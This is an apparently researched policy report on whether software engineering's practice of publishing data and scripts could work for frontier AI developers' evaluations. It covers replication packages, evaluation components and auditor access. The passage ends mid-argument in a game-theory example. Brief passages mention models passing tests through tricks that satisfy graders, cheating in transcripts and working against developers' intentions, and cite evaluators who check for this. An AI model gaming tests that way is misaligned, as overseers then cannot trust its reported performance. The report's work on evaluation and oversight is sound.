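# Whether software engineering's norm of publishing data and scripts can work for frontier AI developers

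## What the norm asks for and what an AI evaluation consists of

Software engineering researchers, who study how people design, build, test and maintain software, expect a published result to come with its data and scripts so that others can rerun the work. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies that train the most capable general AI models publish scores on tests of what their models can do. Customers, governments and safety researchers rely on those scores, but the companies seldom publish the data and scripts behind them.

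Whether the norm can work for frontier AI developers depends on what software engineers actually share and on what an AI evaluation consists of. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the best, so the set of companies that count as frontier developers changes as the technology advances.

### What software engineers share

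The sharing norm is the expectation that researchers publish the data and scripts needed to reproduce their results. Menzies, who helped start the practice, summarizes it in *Retrospective* (2025) as publishing a baseline result, meaning a first score for others to beat, along with the data and scripts that produced it. Such sharing was rare in 2004, but by 2025 the field expected it of nearly every paper.

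The files that accompany a paper form its replication package, which software engineers also call an artifact. For a study that predicts which parts of a program contain bugs, the package might hold measurements of the code, a record of the known bugs, the script that builds the predictor and a page of instructions. The *Open science policies* of the International Conference on Software Engineering (ICSE), the field's main conference, list raw data, analysis scripts, software and containers among the things to share. A container bundles a program with the system software it needs, so that the program runs the same way on another machine. Under ICSE's *Call for Artifacts Submissions* for 2027, reviewers may turn down a package that takes more than 30 minutes to install.

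The norm allows exceptions. ICSE's *Call for Papers* for 2027 makes sharing the default and asks authors who do not share to justify it, but a paper can be accepted without a package. Authors can cite ethical, legal, privacy, technical or economic obstacles. ICSE tells reviewers to trust the reason authors give and not to let missing data influence their verdict. Every paper must still include a short section headed "Data Availability". Other conferences in the field have similar rules. ICSME, which specialises in software maintenance, gives confidential industry data as an example of an acceptable reason, and FSE's *Open science policy* asks authors who cannot disclose their data to say so in the paper.

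The exception is common in some parts of the field. In *Requirements Quality Research Artifacts*, Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) looked at research on how well companies write down what software should do. Of 57 data sets, the original researchers had kept 24 private, for reasons such as an agreement with an industrial partner. Only one of the 57 was in a permanent public archive.

A package makes reproduction and replication easier. Reproduction means rerunning the original scripts on the original data to see whether they give the reported result. Replication means testing the same claim with new data or new methods. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) explains that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers that pass such checks, used the two terms in the opposite sense until 2020, so older computing papers may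 do the same. Neither check requires identical numbers. ICSE looks for agreement within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, with the paper's main claims still holding.

Publishing a package does not guarantee that others can reproduce the results. Muttakin, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research*, found that 91% of the papers at ICSE in 2024 linked to a package, up from 56% in 2015. They then spent about 650 hours trying to run 100 packages from that decade. Forty ran in full, and 14 of those reproduced the original results.

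### One evaluation, taken apart

An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. In an invented example, a developer announces that its new model solved 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%, and nobody outside the company has seen the tasks. In each task, the model is given a faulty computer program to repair. It reads and edits the files and can run the program any number of times. When it stops, separate software tests the repair.

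That number depends on seven pieces, the first of which is the set of task items. A task item is one question or assignment together with its answer or scoring rule. Here, each item consists of a faulty program, a description of the fault and the tests that a good repair must pass. Items can be defective. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers, describes a flaw found in a public benchmark, where a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, while the tests check only one location. A capable model can then fail because the instructions are incomplete.

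The 200 items form a held-out test set, meaning the developer keeps them private so that no model trains on them. This guards against contamination, which is the presence of task items or their answers in a model's training data or within its reach during the test. A contaminated model may reproduce a repair that it could not have worked out itself.

A model by itself takes in text or images and produces an output. To open files and run programs, it needs a scaffold, which consists of the prompts, tools and code it uses to attempt the task items. Anthropic points out that anyone who tests an AI agent is testing the scaffold and the model together. The 62% is therefore a score for both, and the same model might score lower with worse tools.

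The grader decides whether an attempt counts as a success. It can be ordinary code, another AI model or a person. Code is fast and gives the same verdict every time, but it can reject a good answer that its programmer did not foresee. An AI grader handles open-ended work better, but its verdicts vary from run to run. In one flight-booking test, the grader marked an attempt by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as a failure, even though the model had found a loophole in the airline's rules and got the customer a better outcome than the test's designers had planned for.

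A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training. It contains the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers keep changing a model until release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the version outsiders test beforehand may differ considerably from the one customers get, so a product name alone doesn't identify which version scored 62%.

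Each task item also has a transcript, the full record of what the model wrote and did. From it, a reader can tell whether a model failed because it could not find the fault, refused to try, or had a broken tool. The reader can also see whether a pass came from a real repair or from a trick that satisfied the tests.

The last two pieces are the score table, which has one row per attempt, marked pass or fail, and the analysis script, which turns the rows into the published figure. The script matters because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the figure depends on how the script combines attempts. Suppose that a model always solves 74 of the 200 tasks, never solves 26, and solves each of the other 100 half the time. With one attempt per task, it will average 62%, and 95% of fresh runs will land between about 57% and 67%. With three attempts per task, the same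 model will average 81% if one success is enough, a rule known as pass@3, and 43% if all three attempts must succeed.

With these pieces to hand, a reproduction can go to different depths:

- An outsider who has the score table and the analysis script can recompute the 62%.
- Someone with the transcripts and the grader can mark the model's work again.
- A full rerun takes the task items, the scaffold, the grader and some way of using the checkpoint.

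A replication requires much less from the developer. An outsider writes new repair tasks, gives them to the model and checks whether it solves a similar share of them.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclosed about their flagship models as of May 2025. Twelve published results from capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM also published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to rerun those tests, and neither is a frontier developer. None disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test data. Four companies reported results from risk tests at release, and only IBM made them reproducible.

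Outside evaluators working with a developer may see more. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of information a developer can give them about its internal tests. At the lowest level, the developer makes statements about its results. The middle level adds a description of the method, the number of task items and the margin of error. At the highest, evaluators read full internal reports and transcripts, and may also learn how the scaffold works. In practice, evaluators often get little information. The last column below is a rough guide on that basis, since arrangements differ between companies and models.

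| Piece | What an outsider can check with it | Who normally sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Task items | Whether the tasks are clear, solvable and relevant to the claim, and whether copies were already on the web | Everyone, for a public benchmark; only the developer, for a private test |
| Scaffold | How much help the model had from prompts and tools | Kept inside; shown to auditors with the fullest access |
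| Grader | Whether a "pass" means a working repair | Mostly kept inside; auditors may get a description |
| Checkpoint | Whether the same model scores about 62% again | Weights kept inside; auditors can sometimes send it prompts before release |
| Transcripts | How the model arrived at each pass or failure | Kept inside; shown to auditors with the fullest access |
| Score table | Which tasks the model passed, and whether they add up to 124 | The total is public; the rows mostly stay inside |
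| Analysis script | How the rows became 62%, and which attempts counted | Mostly kept inside; auditors may get a description of the method |

### Publishing and showing to auditors

A developer can publish any of these pieces, making it available for anyone to download, including competitors and people who distrust the company. It can also let a chosen auditor examine the piece on agreed terms. An auditor here means any outside party that checks a developer's claims about its models or practices, whether a company, a non-profit group or a government institute. An embedded evaluator is an auditor whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

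The software engineering conference ICSE has separate badges for sharing artifacts with the public and with reviewers. To earn the "Artifacts Available" badge, authors must place their artifacts in a permanent public archive. For "Artifacts Evaluated", they only need to let ICSE's reviewers examine the artifacts, and may keep them from everyone else. Where a study depends on proprietary data, the conference asks for stand-in data that demonstrate the analysis. Still, the norm is public access. ICSE wants artifacts to be available online without a paywall, a registration form or a request to the authors.

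Frontier developers publish the score, and when they share the material behind it, they mostly share it with auditors, under contracts that vary from case to case. Brundage and colleagues base their auditing proposal on "deep, secure access to non-public information". In their scheme, the company's board and executives get the auditor's full report, as do regulators in some cases, and the public gets a summary or a redacted version. Redacted information is removed before publication, either at the developer's request or because the developer has a right to remove it. Developers also publish risk reports, which are their own arguments about how dangerous their models are, and often have a fuller private version.

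Access to the model is separate from access to documents. Black-box access lets an outsider send a model inputs and see only its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. White-box access also covers the model's internal workings, such as the intermediate values it computes. Charnock and colleagues place a partial level, grey-box access, between the two.

An auditor can have access to the model without access to the evaluation materials, or the reverse. In the 200-task case, an auditor with black-box access could try new repair tasks on the model without seeing the developer's tasks. Another auditor might read all 200 transcripts in the company's office and never prompt the model. If the second auditor then announces that the 62% figure is sound, the public has an expert's judgment but still cannot repeat the check.

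## How software engineering came to expect published data and scripts

Software engineering took the idea of compulsory sharing from machine learning. In 2004 Tim Menzies and Jelber Sayyad-Shirabad, two researchers who wanted to apply machine learning to software projects, attended a workshop in Chicago that disappointed them. Menzies (2023), in *Model Review*, recalls that they asked that night why their field did not follow the example of machine learning researchers. They wanted conclusions to be reproducible and anyone who published a paper to publish its data too.

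Colleagues doubted that this would work. In 2006 Lionel Briand, a well-known software engineering researcher, predicted that "no one will give you data". In the 2025 retrospective, Menzies describes such refusals as a first phase, followed by grudging acceptance and then a period in which researchers treated the shared data as a baseline against which every new method had to be compared.

### The PROMISE project

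Menzies and Sayyad-Shirabad went ahead with PROMISE, a project that combined a yearly conference on predictive models in software engineering with an online data repository. The repository grew to hundreds of data sets on questions such as which code contains bugs, how much work a project will take and how long a reported problem stays open. Contributors put all their data into it, and later papers often refined the analysis of the same data. Someone with a new method could therefore download the data, compare the method with earlier scores and present the comparison at the conference.

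Filling the repository took a lot of manual work. In regular week-long sprints, Menzies's students went through the contents pages of recent conferences and journals and wrote to authors to ask for the files behind their papers.

Other people who wrote to authors had mixed results. *Ways of obtaining empirical data in software engineering* (2013), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, describes sending one or two such requests a week. Some authors sent the files, and others did so on condition that the blogger not share them. For *Let's Stop Building at the Feet of Giants* (2023), Frattini, Montgomery and colleagues tried to recover data sets and tools from research on the quality of software requirements. They wrote to 35 authors, sent two reminders and offered help with archiving. After 70 days, 19 authors had answered, and the effort had improved access to seven data sets. Authors confirmed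 that another 21 would stay unavailable. Six were too sensitive to release, and the other 15 were lost because the authors could no longer find the files or reach the person they thought had them. Archiving the data at the time of publication would have prevented those losses.

The PROMISE conference struggled at first. Menzies credits its later standing to four researchers who joined the steering committee: Gary Boetticher, Elaine Weyuker, Thomas Ostrand and Guenther Ruhe. By 2008 it was a two-day event with 70 attendees. The repository eventually outgrew its original host and moved to Zenodo, the public archive of the physics laboratory CERN. In *The SEACRAFT Repository of Empirical Software Engineering Data*, Menzies, Krishna and Pryor (2017) point out that researchers had already worked with most of the data, so newcomers could find earlier results to compare with their own.

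### A paper that invited others to beat it

The project's best-known product is a 2007 paper on defect prediction by Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank. Defect prediction uses measurements of a program, such as each part's length and number of branches, to estimate which parts are most likely to contain bugs. Testers can then spend most of their time on those parts.

Through the 1990s, researchers argued about which measurements to use for predicting software defects, mostly on theoretical grounds because they had little data. Some doubted that measurements of the code itself were any use beyond a count of its lines. A 2007 paper tested about three dozen measurements in each of seven data sets from NASA projects and discarded those that did not improve the predictions. Only two or three remained in each data set, and no single measurement remained in most of the data sets, so none was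 best in general. Predictors that combined several measurements still did much better than the existing baselines.

The authors published all their data and scripts and used data-mining software that anyone could obtain. In their conclusion, they asked other researchers to improve on the results and wrote that "this paper will be a success if it is quickly superseded". Menzies thinks this explains the paper's popularity, since supervisors could give it to graduate students as a ready-made first project.

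The paper attracted a great deal of attention. According to Menzies, in 2016 it received more citations per month than any other paper in software engineering, and by 2025 it had 1,924 citations on Google Scholar. The repository had another 1,242. By 2018, a fifth of the leading papers in *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, one of the field's main journals, used data from PROMISE's first decade. These figures come from one of the paper's authors and do not separate the effect of sharing from the appeal of the topic, but they show that the authors still received credit after giving everything away.

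### Data that nobody had to ask for

A second community, Mining Software Repositories (MSR), grew up alongside PROMISE. Its members study the records that software projects produce, such as code change histories and bug reports. According to the researcher Premkumar Devanbu, whom Menzies cites, MSR researchers mostly gathered new data, while PROMISE researchers mostly reanalysed data they already had.

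The kind of data also changed. Steffen Herbold, a member of the PROMISE steering committee, told Menzies that early PROMISE data sets often contained finished measurements without the raw records. MSR researchers moved to raw records and fast tools for processing them. Many researchers now collect fresh data with a script whenever they need it, so they have less need for stored data sets. Herbold warns that they often skip the quality checks that a curated collection would get.

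Briand's prediction probably failed in large part because open-source developers work in public. A researcher can study a thousand open-source projects without needing companies to hand over their files. Menzies also suspects that the growing strength of open source encouraged the founders of PROMISE to persist.

MSR became a large annual conference while PROMISE shrank. Gema Rodríguez-Pérez, another researcher Menzies consulted, thinks PROMISE no longer stands out partly because the norm spread. Nearly every software engineering paper is now supposed to come with data, so a conference cannot distinguish itself by asking for it.

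### How far the practice spread

According to The Shape of Code in 2013, links to data had been rare until about a year earlier. Three later studies counted such links. *Understanding and Improving Artifact Sharing in Software Engineering Research* (Timperley, Herckis and colleagues, 2021) covered three leading conferences and a journal. *Research Artifacts in Software Engineering Publications* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) covered four conferences over a later period, and Muttakin and colleagues covered ten years of ICSE alone.

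| Study | Papers | How the researchers found artifacts | Share of papers with an artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timperley and colleagues | 1,434 papers from ICSE, FSE, ASE and the journal EMSE, 2014 to 2018 | Software extracted the web addresses, and the researchers checked them by hand | 50.56% in 2014, 69.47% in 2018 |
| Liu and colleagues | 2,196 full papers from ICSE, FSE, ASE and ISSTA, 2017 to 2022 | Two researchers searched each paper separately and compared notes; they found 1,487 papers with artifacts | 60.5% in 2017, 78.3% in 2022 |
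| Muttakin and colleagues | 1,372 ICSE papers, 2015 to 2024 | They searched for keywords, then read the paper, then searched the web if the paper mentioned a package without a link | 79.08% overall, 91.03% in 2024 |

All three studies show a rise, but the percentages depend on what the researchers count. Liu and colleagues found artifacts for 97 of 138 papers from ICSE 2021, and Muttakin and colleagues found links for 121 of the same 138. Timperley and colleagues counted any outside material that a paper linked to, from a copy of a questionnaire to a complete replication package.

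Even when a paper links to its files, they can disappear. When Timperley and colleagues tried the links in early 2019, about 14% no longer worked, rising to 26% for papers from 2014. Liu and colleagues found that 32.6% of the artifacts on temporary drives such as Dropbox had gone, compared with 11.8% on personal homepages and about 7% on GitHub and dedicated archives. Authors have been moving towards the safer hosts. None of the artifacts from 2017 was on Zenodo, a dedicated archive, but 16% of those from 2022 were.

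Muttakin and colleagues went furthest in checking whether the packages worked. Of the 1,085 ICSE papers with a link, 941 had a package that they could still open, and 796 of those packages contained something to run. They tested 100 of these 796. Of the 100, 40 ran in full, 24 ran in part and 36 did not run at all. Only 13 of the 40 that ran in full did so without changes. Of those 40, 14 reproduced the original results, 12 gave different results and two produced no output. For the remaining 12, the researchers could not tell whether the output matched the paper, because the package did not explain how to compare them.

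If those 100 packages are typical, about 110 of the 1,372 papers, or 8%, came with a package that an experienced programmer could use to reproduce the results in full. The other results may still be correct. The researchers limited the time they spent on poorly documented packages, which the packages' own authors might have got running in minutes.

Most of the obstacles were mundane, such as instructions that omitted the required operating system, hardware or software versions, or steps that the authors knew by heart. The researchers lost five hours to one missing setting in a command. Good instructions helped a great deal. No package ran if it had none of the five kinds of documentation that the researchers looked for, while 85.7% ran if they had all five. Newer packages were not reliably better. Eight of the 11 packages from 2021 ran in full, compared with seven of the 22 from 2024.

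Timperley and colleagues also surveyed 153 authors, whose answers help to explain why so many packages are poor. Authors said they shared artifacts to support their claims, to let others build on the work and to follow good practice. But many felt that preparing a careful package did little for their careers and took time they could have spent on the next paper. Some feared that a rival would use the data first or that someone would find a mistake. Packages also often depend on a student, and nobody maintains them after the student graduates. Of 130 respondents who described problems with other people's artifacts, 103 had found instructions unclear and 28 had rebuilt an artifact themselves.

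The norm is weaker outside the leading conferences, even in the area where PROMISE began. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (Destefanis, Yousefi and colleagues, 2026) covers a random sample of 101 papers published from 2019 to 2023 in 74 journals and conferences. Two auditors read each paper. Sixty-seven papers identified their data precisely, but only 19 linked to their code. Of the 67 that identified their data, 24 had at least one broken link. The auditors also scored each paper on 27 yes-or-no questions about whether a reader could identify, obtain and reuse its data and tools, and the median paper got about half the points.

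Nearly all of these experiments reused existing data, most often from PROMISE. An author can identify a public data set in a single line, but publishing usable scripts takes effort, which may be why the audit found data so much more often than code. Because so few of the experiments used new data, the 66.3% is also weak evidence of how willing these authors would be to release new data of their own.

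### Badges and rules

Conferences first offered to review artifacts and only later told authors to share them. FSE set up the field's first artifact evaluation committee in 2011, and ICSE followed in 2019. These committees reviewed an artifact only after the conference had accepted the paper, and only if the authors volunteered it, so a bad artifact could not get a paper rejected. Timperley and colleagues counted 196 papers with artifacts at FSE between 2015 and 2018. Authors submitted artifacts for review from only 74 of these papers, and 64 passed.

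Authors whose packages pass can receive one of the ACM's badges. The "Artifacts Evaluated" badge has two grades. A "Functional" package must be documented, complete, in working order and relevant to the paper. A "Reusable" package must also be good enough for others to adapt to new purposes. The separate "Results Validated" badge goes to papers whose main results another team has also obtained. ICSE awards it only to papers from earlier years, and asks for a peer-reviewed publication that reports the other team's work. A badge does not guarantee that a package will keep working. Muttakin and colleagues describe a package from ICSE 2023 that had earned the "Reusable" grade but crashed when a later user tried it.

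The rules for authors have also become firmer. ICSME encouraged authors of accepted papers to make their data public in 2018, and by 2026 it expected authors to share by default. ESEC/FSE 2020, that year's edition of FSE, asked for a statement on data availability with each submission. ESEM 2026, a conference on empirical software engineering, has one of the strictest policies. Like ICSE, it requires a "Data Availability" section, and the organisers may reject a paper without review if that section is missing.

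Reviewers do not check artifacts very deeply. ICSME asks them to say whether the promised files are there, but does not require them to run anything. At ICSE, verifiability is one of five criteria for judging a paper, and one reviewer looks at the artifacts. But under its open science policy, reviewers are invited, not required, to inspect them.

Liu and colleagues credit the conferences' efforts for the rise in sharing, but the timing only partly supports this. The share of papers with artifacts had already reached 69% in 2018, before ICSE had an artifact committee and while ICSME was still only encouraging its authors. By then, much of the sharing must have come from habit and self-interest. The conferences had a clearer effect on how authors shared. After they began to recommend a "Data Availability" section, the proportion of links in such a section rose from 5.0% in 2017–2021 to 11.4%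 in 2022.

### Results that rest on confidential data

Companies often refused to release data, as Briand had expected. Several authors surveyed by Timperley and colleagues could not share because of a contract with an industrial partner. One had asked a partner for permission to publish an anonymised version, but the partner refused because it feared that someone might use the data to start a lawsuit.

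For such cases, Menzies suggests demonstrating the method on public data. Suppose a researcher builds a bug predictor from a telephone company's code but is not allowed to release the code. The researcher can run the same scripts on a public PROMISE data set, then publish the scripts and the result from the public data. Readers can rerun that analysis, see whether the method works as described and compare it with other methods on the same data. They still have to take the researcher's word for how accurate the predictor was on the telephone company's code.

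Conferences suggest other partial remedies. *Submitting to ICSE2026* invites industry authors to share their analysis scripts along with the data behind their charts, an anonymised subset, or totals for the whole data set. ESEM 2026 offers model statements that authors can adapt. In one, researchers using a company's bug records withhold the records but publish their analysis scripts and enough summary statistics for others to combine the study with similar ones. In another, the company regards its staffing levels and the performance of its internal tools as trade secrets, so the researchers publish only overall statistics, their survey questions and a full account of the method. ESEM accepts this as sufficient.

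### Six conditions that let the norm work

This history suggests six conditions for a working norm of publishing data and scripts. The list is this report's inference, and none of the researchers cited here gives such a list.

1. **The sharer gains.** The authors of the 2007 paper received citations and saw others build on their work. The gain has to outweigh the effort, and the state of many packages suggests that authors see enough benefit to post their files but too little to make them easy to use. Menzies believes that companies could gain from sharing as well, by attracting researchers to their problems.

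2. **The data survive publication.** A record of which parts of a NASA program contained bugs remains accurate however many people read it. Researchers went on using the PROMISE data for well over a decade, until Menzies began to complain that they were relying on old data for too long.

3. **A stranger can rerun the work.** The 2007 study needed only public data and freely available software. Muttakin and colleagues tested their 100 packages on six personal computers and one large server. When a package failed, the usual cause was poor preparation, which its authors could have fixed. Outsiders seldom lacked some essential part that only the authors could own.

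4. **Confidential cases stay exceptional.** Most of the field's authors can share if they choose to. Of the 153 people who answered Timperley and colleagues' survey, 139 were academic researchers, and open-source projects supply plenty of public material. Research on software requirements depends more heavily on company documents, and there the norm is much weaker. Before Frattini and colleagues wrote to the authors, outsiders could obtain only seven of the 57 data sets in their sample.

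5. **Confidential cases have a substitute check.** A researcher with secret data can still show that the method works on a public reference set. This requires a public set that resembles the secret one, and a method that outsiders are allowed to run.

6. **Someone can refuse a result that lacks its data.** Academics need journals and conferences to accept their papers, which gives editors and organisers the power to set terms. The evidence for this condition is the weakest of the six, because sharing became common while most venues were only encouraging it. Even ESEM 2026 threatens to reject papers that lack a statement about their data, and still accepts papers whose authors give a good reason for withholding the data themselves.

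## What a developer gains and risks by publishing

Menzies claims that industry "can get any research it wants" by publishing a baseline result with its data and scripts. If that were true of frontier developers, publishing would meet the first of the six conditions, that the sharer gains, without outside pressure.

Suppose a company's bug predictor finds 60% of the bugs in its code. The company publishes its code measurements, bug records, script and score. A graduate student downloads the files, tries another method and finds 65%. The student gets a paper and perhaps citations, the company gets a method that already works on its own data, and the next student has to beat 65%. The company pays nobody for this work, and it can compare rival methods by their scores because everyone tests on the same data.

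Menzies's evidence comes from defect prediction, which did find commercial uses. One predictor, which Misirli and colleagues built for a telecommunications company, caught 87% of the defects in its code and cut inspection effort by 72%. But the data in the 2007 paper came from NASA, so firms that had not supplied the data got much of the benefit. Those who share data also cannot choose what outsiders work on. Researchers kept using PROMISE's oldest data for so long that Menzies changed the policy of the journal *Automated Software Engineering*, which now rejects without review papers based on the data sets he collected in 2005.

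### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI released the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5, figures that frontier developers usually keep private. Its chief scientist, Pachocki, published them in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge collection of text. The loss measures how poorly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

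Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results over all N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | earlier tokens)

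According to *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026), the chart shows a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

In effect, OpenAI published a score table with one row per model. Outsiders have neither the models' weights nor the test text, which comes from OpenAI's internal source code, so they could analyse the figures but not recompute any of them. Raschka would also like to see the loss plotted against the computation that went into each model.

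METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had an analysis ready two days later. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss, which meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are drawn. METR's range is roughly four to ten times, according to a Swedish news summary, Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

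It is not possible to tell from the figures alone how much of this break is real. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collects several doubts. OpenAI admits that the test text is small, and the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to guess, so switching to them would raise the loss per token even if the model predicted the text just as well. Progress before 2026 would then look slower than it was, and the later speed-up would look larger. Anyone with the test text could count its tokens under both tokenizers and correct for the change.

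The cause is uncertain too. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. In this account, the company fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once, around March 2026. A temporary catch-up and a lasting acceleration would both produce a steep fall at first, so they look much the same with less than a year of data after the break.

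It is also unclear how well the loss measures what a model can do. Techkoll reports that two indexes of model capability show no matching break. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

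OpenAI still got a lot of outside work in return for publishing 13 data points. Within about a week, it had METR's analysis, a rival explanation and a list of possible measurement errors. On 4 December a competitor, Anthropic, responded "in kind" by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that AI companies rarely share such data.

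The two companies measured loss on different texts, though, so METR warns against comparing the curves directly, according to Techkoll. Readers can only compare each company's results with its own earlier ones, whereas PROMISE researchers could rank their methods because they all downloaded the same data.

METR's own published work has attracted a more thorough reanalysis. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete, based on how long the task would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the estimates because METR had treated the human times as exact. The estimated doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves rose by 28–47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts. AI wrote practically all the code for this project, so outside reanalysis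 of this kind is starting to take less human effort. One possible bias remained untested, and ErnestScribbler asked METR for the data to test it.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, wants AI companies to publish data on how fast their training methods improve, which would help show whether AI systems that improve their own software could set off runaway progress. Outside researchers who use a company's data choose their own questions, as they did with PROMISE, and their answers may not suit the company. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about AI's performance on their internal work to argue that AI is far less capable than well-known forecasts suggest. At an 80% success rate, task lengths extrapolated from METR's measurements were 33 times those in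 OpenAI's figures and 41 times those in Google's.

### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, nearly seven weeks before it published the loss data, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Outsiders could check these results much more fully than the loss data, even without access to the model. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). About 325 of the manuscripts (45%) came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

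Lean is a language for writing mathematics so that a program can check every step. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the numbers as 2k and 2m, states that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), and concludes that the sum is twice a whole number. If the author had written 2(k − m) by mistake, the checker would reject that line. The checker applies the same fixed rules whether a professor or an AI model wrote the proof, and it needs no prompts, transcripts or weights, because the file contains the whole argument. A person only has to confirm that the formal statement at the top expresses the intended problem.

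An evaluation score is a claim about how often a model succeeds under certain conditions. In the invented 200-task test, the developer could publish all 124 successful repairs, and anyone could run the tests to confirm that they work. That would not show that the model wrote them without help, that it had only one attempt at each task, or that it had never seen the answers in training. To check how the developer trained and tested the model, an outsider needs either the model or records that the developer could not have edited.

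The mathematics release has the same gap. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. If the model solved or made progress on 372 of them, that is a rate of about 9%. Outsiders can check the formal proofs one by one, but they cannot check the rate this way because it depends on how OpenAI chose the problems and what happened with the other 3,600 or so.

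OpenAI got credit for the mathematics without showing rivals how it had trained the model. The withdrawals were a small drawback, since they affected 0.4% of the manuscripts. But the prospect of credit also leads developers to publish their successes and leave out their failures, and outsiders need both to calculate a success rate.

### Reasons to withhold evaluation data

Publishing some evaluation data could harm people unconnected to the developer. A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon needs realistic questions and correct answers, and the answer key could serve as instructions. Transcripts can be more dangerous than task items because they may record every step of a successful attempt. Cybersecurity tests raise the same problem. In July 2026, OpenAI's research infrastructure was breached during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. *dprkay's Shortform*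 (dprkay, 2026) links to a brief report OpenAI published on the incident. A full transcript might also have shown other attackers which commands worked.

Publishing can also expose outsiders' personal data. A test may use real conversations with customers, or a model may read real emails and web pages while it works on a task. The transcript then contains details about people who never agreed to publication. Developers can avoid most of this exposure by inventing the tasks, and can remove names from the remaining transcripts, although other details may still identify someone.

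Publishing can also harm society, depending on what the developer releases. Public task items can end up in the training data of later models, which weakens the test for everyone, and public weights let anyone run a model without the developer's safeguards.

The harm from helping rivals falls mainly on the firm. Pachocki acknowledges that the loss figures give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Rivals would learn more from fuller evaluation data. They could find a model's weaknesses in task-by-task scores, copy the engineering work in a scaffold, and train their own models on the transcripts. Even a chart without model names reveals some information. METR published one of Anthropic's models but could share almost none of the data behind it. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public models, so dprkay inferred that they were versions of those models. dprkay also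 guessed the product family of a third from its timing and high score.

When publishing helps a developer's rivals, their gain partly offsets the developer's loss from society's point of view, and customers may benefit from the competition. But this help harms society if it speeds up a race that leaves too little time for safety work, or if it lets a careless developer catch up. People who think AI is advancing too fast will give these harms more weight than people who worry about a few companies dominating the market.

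The legal risks of publishing can harm the developer alone or others as well. If a developer bought its task items from a supplier, publishing them might break a contract or infringe copyright, and the supplier would lose too. Publication might also give evidence to someone who wants to sue, as one company feared in the survey by Timperley and colleagues. That would hurt the developer, but it would help the person who was harmed if the complaint is justified.

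Embarrassment from publishing harms only the firm. Outsiders may find a broken grader, a low score that the developer left out of its announcement, or a transcript in which the model cheats, and the public is better off knowing about all of these. Under a recent agreement, Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models work against their developers' intentions, is assessing models inside OpenAI. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because a single transcript can reveal both a failure and a trade secret.

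These reasons apply to different pieces of an evaluation. If an answer key is dangerous, a developer has good reason to withhold it, and perhaps the transcripts that go with it, but not the script that turns pass and fail marks into a percentage. The danger also does not apply to the score table of an ordinary programming test, where a developer's reasons for secrecy are mostly commercial.

### Why two developers may both withhold

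Even when publication would benefit developers as a group, each may prefer to let the others do it. Suppose that developers A and B each decide once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to publish their evaluation data. All the numbers here are invented:

- A developer that publishes gains 2 from outside analysis and credit.
- It also pays 5, of which 2 covers preparation and embarrassment and 3 is lost advantage over its rival.
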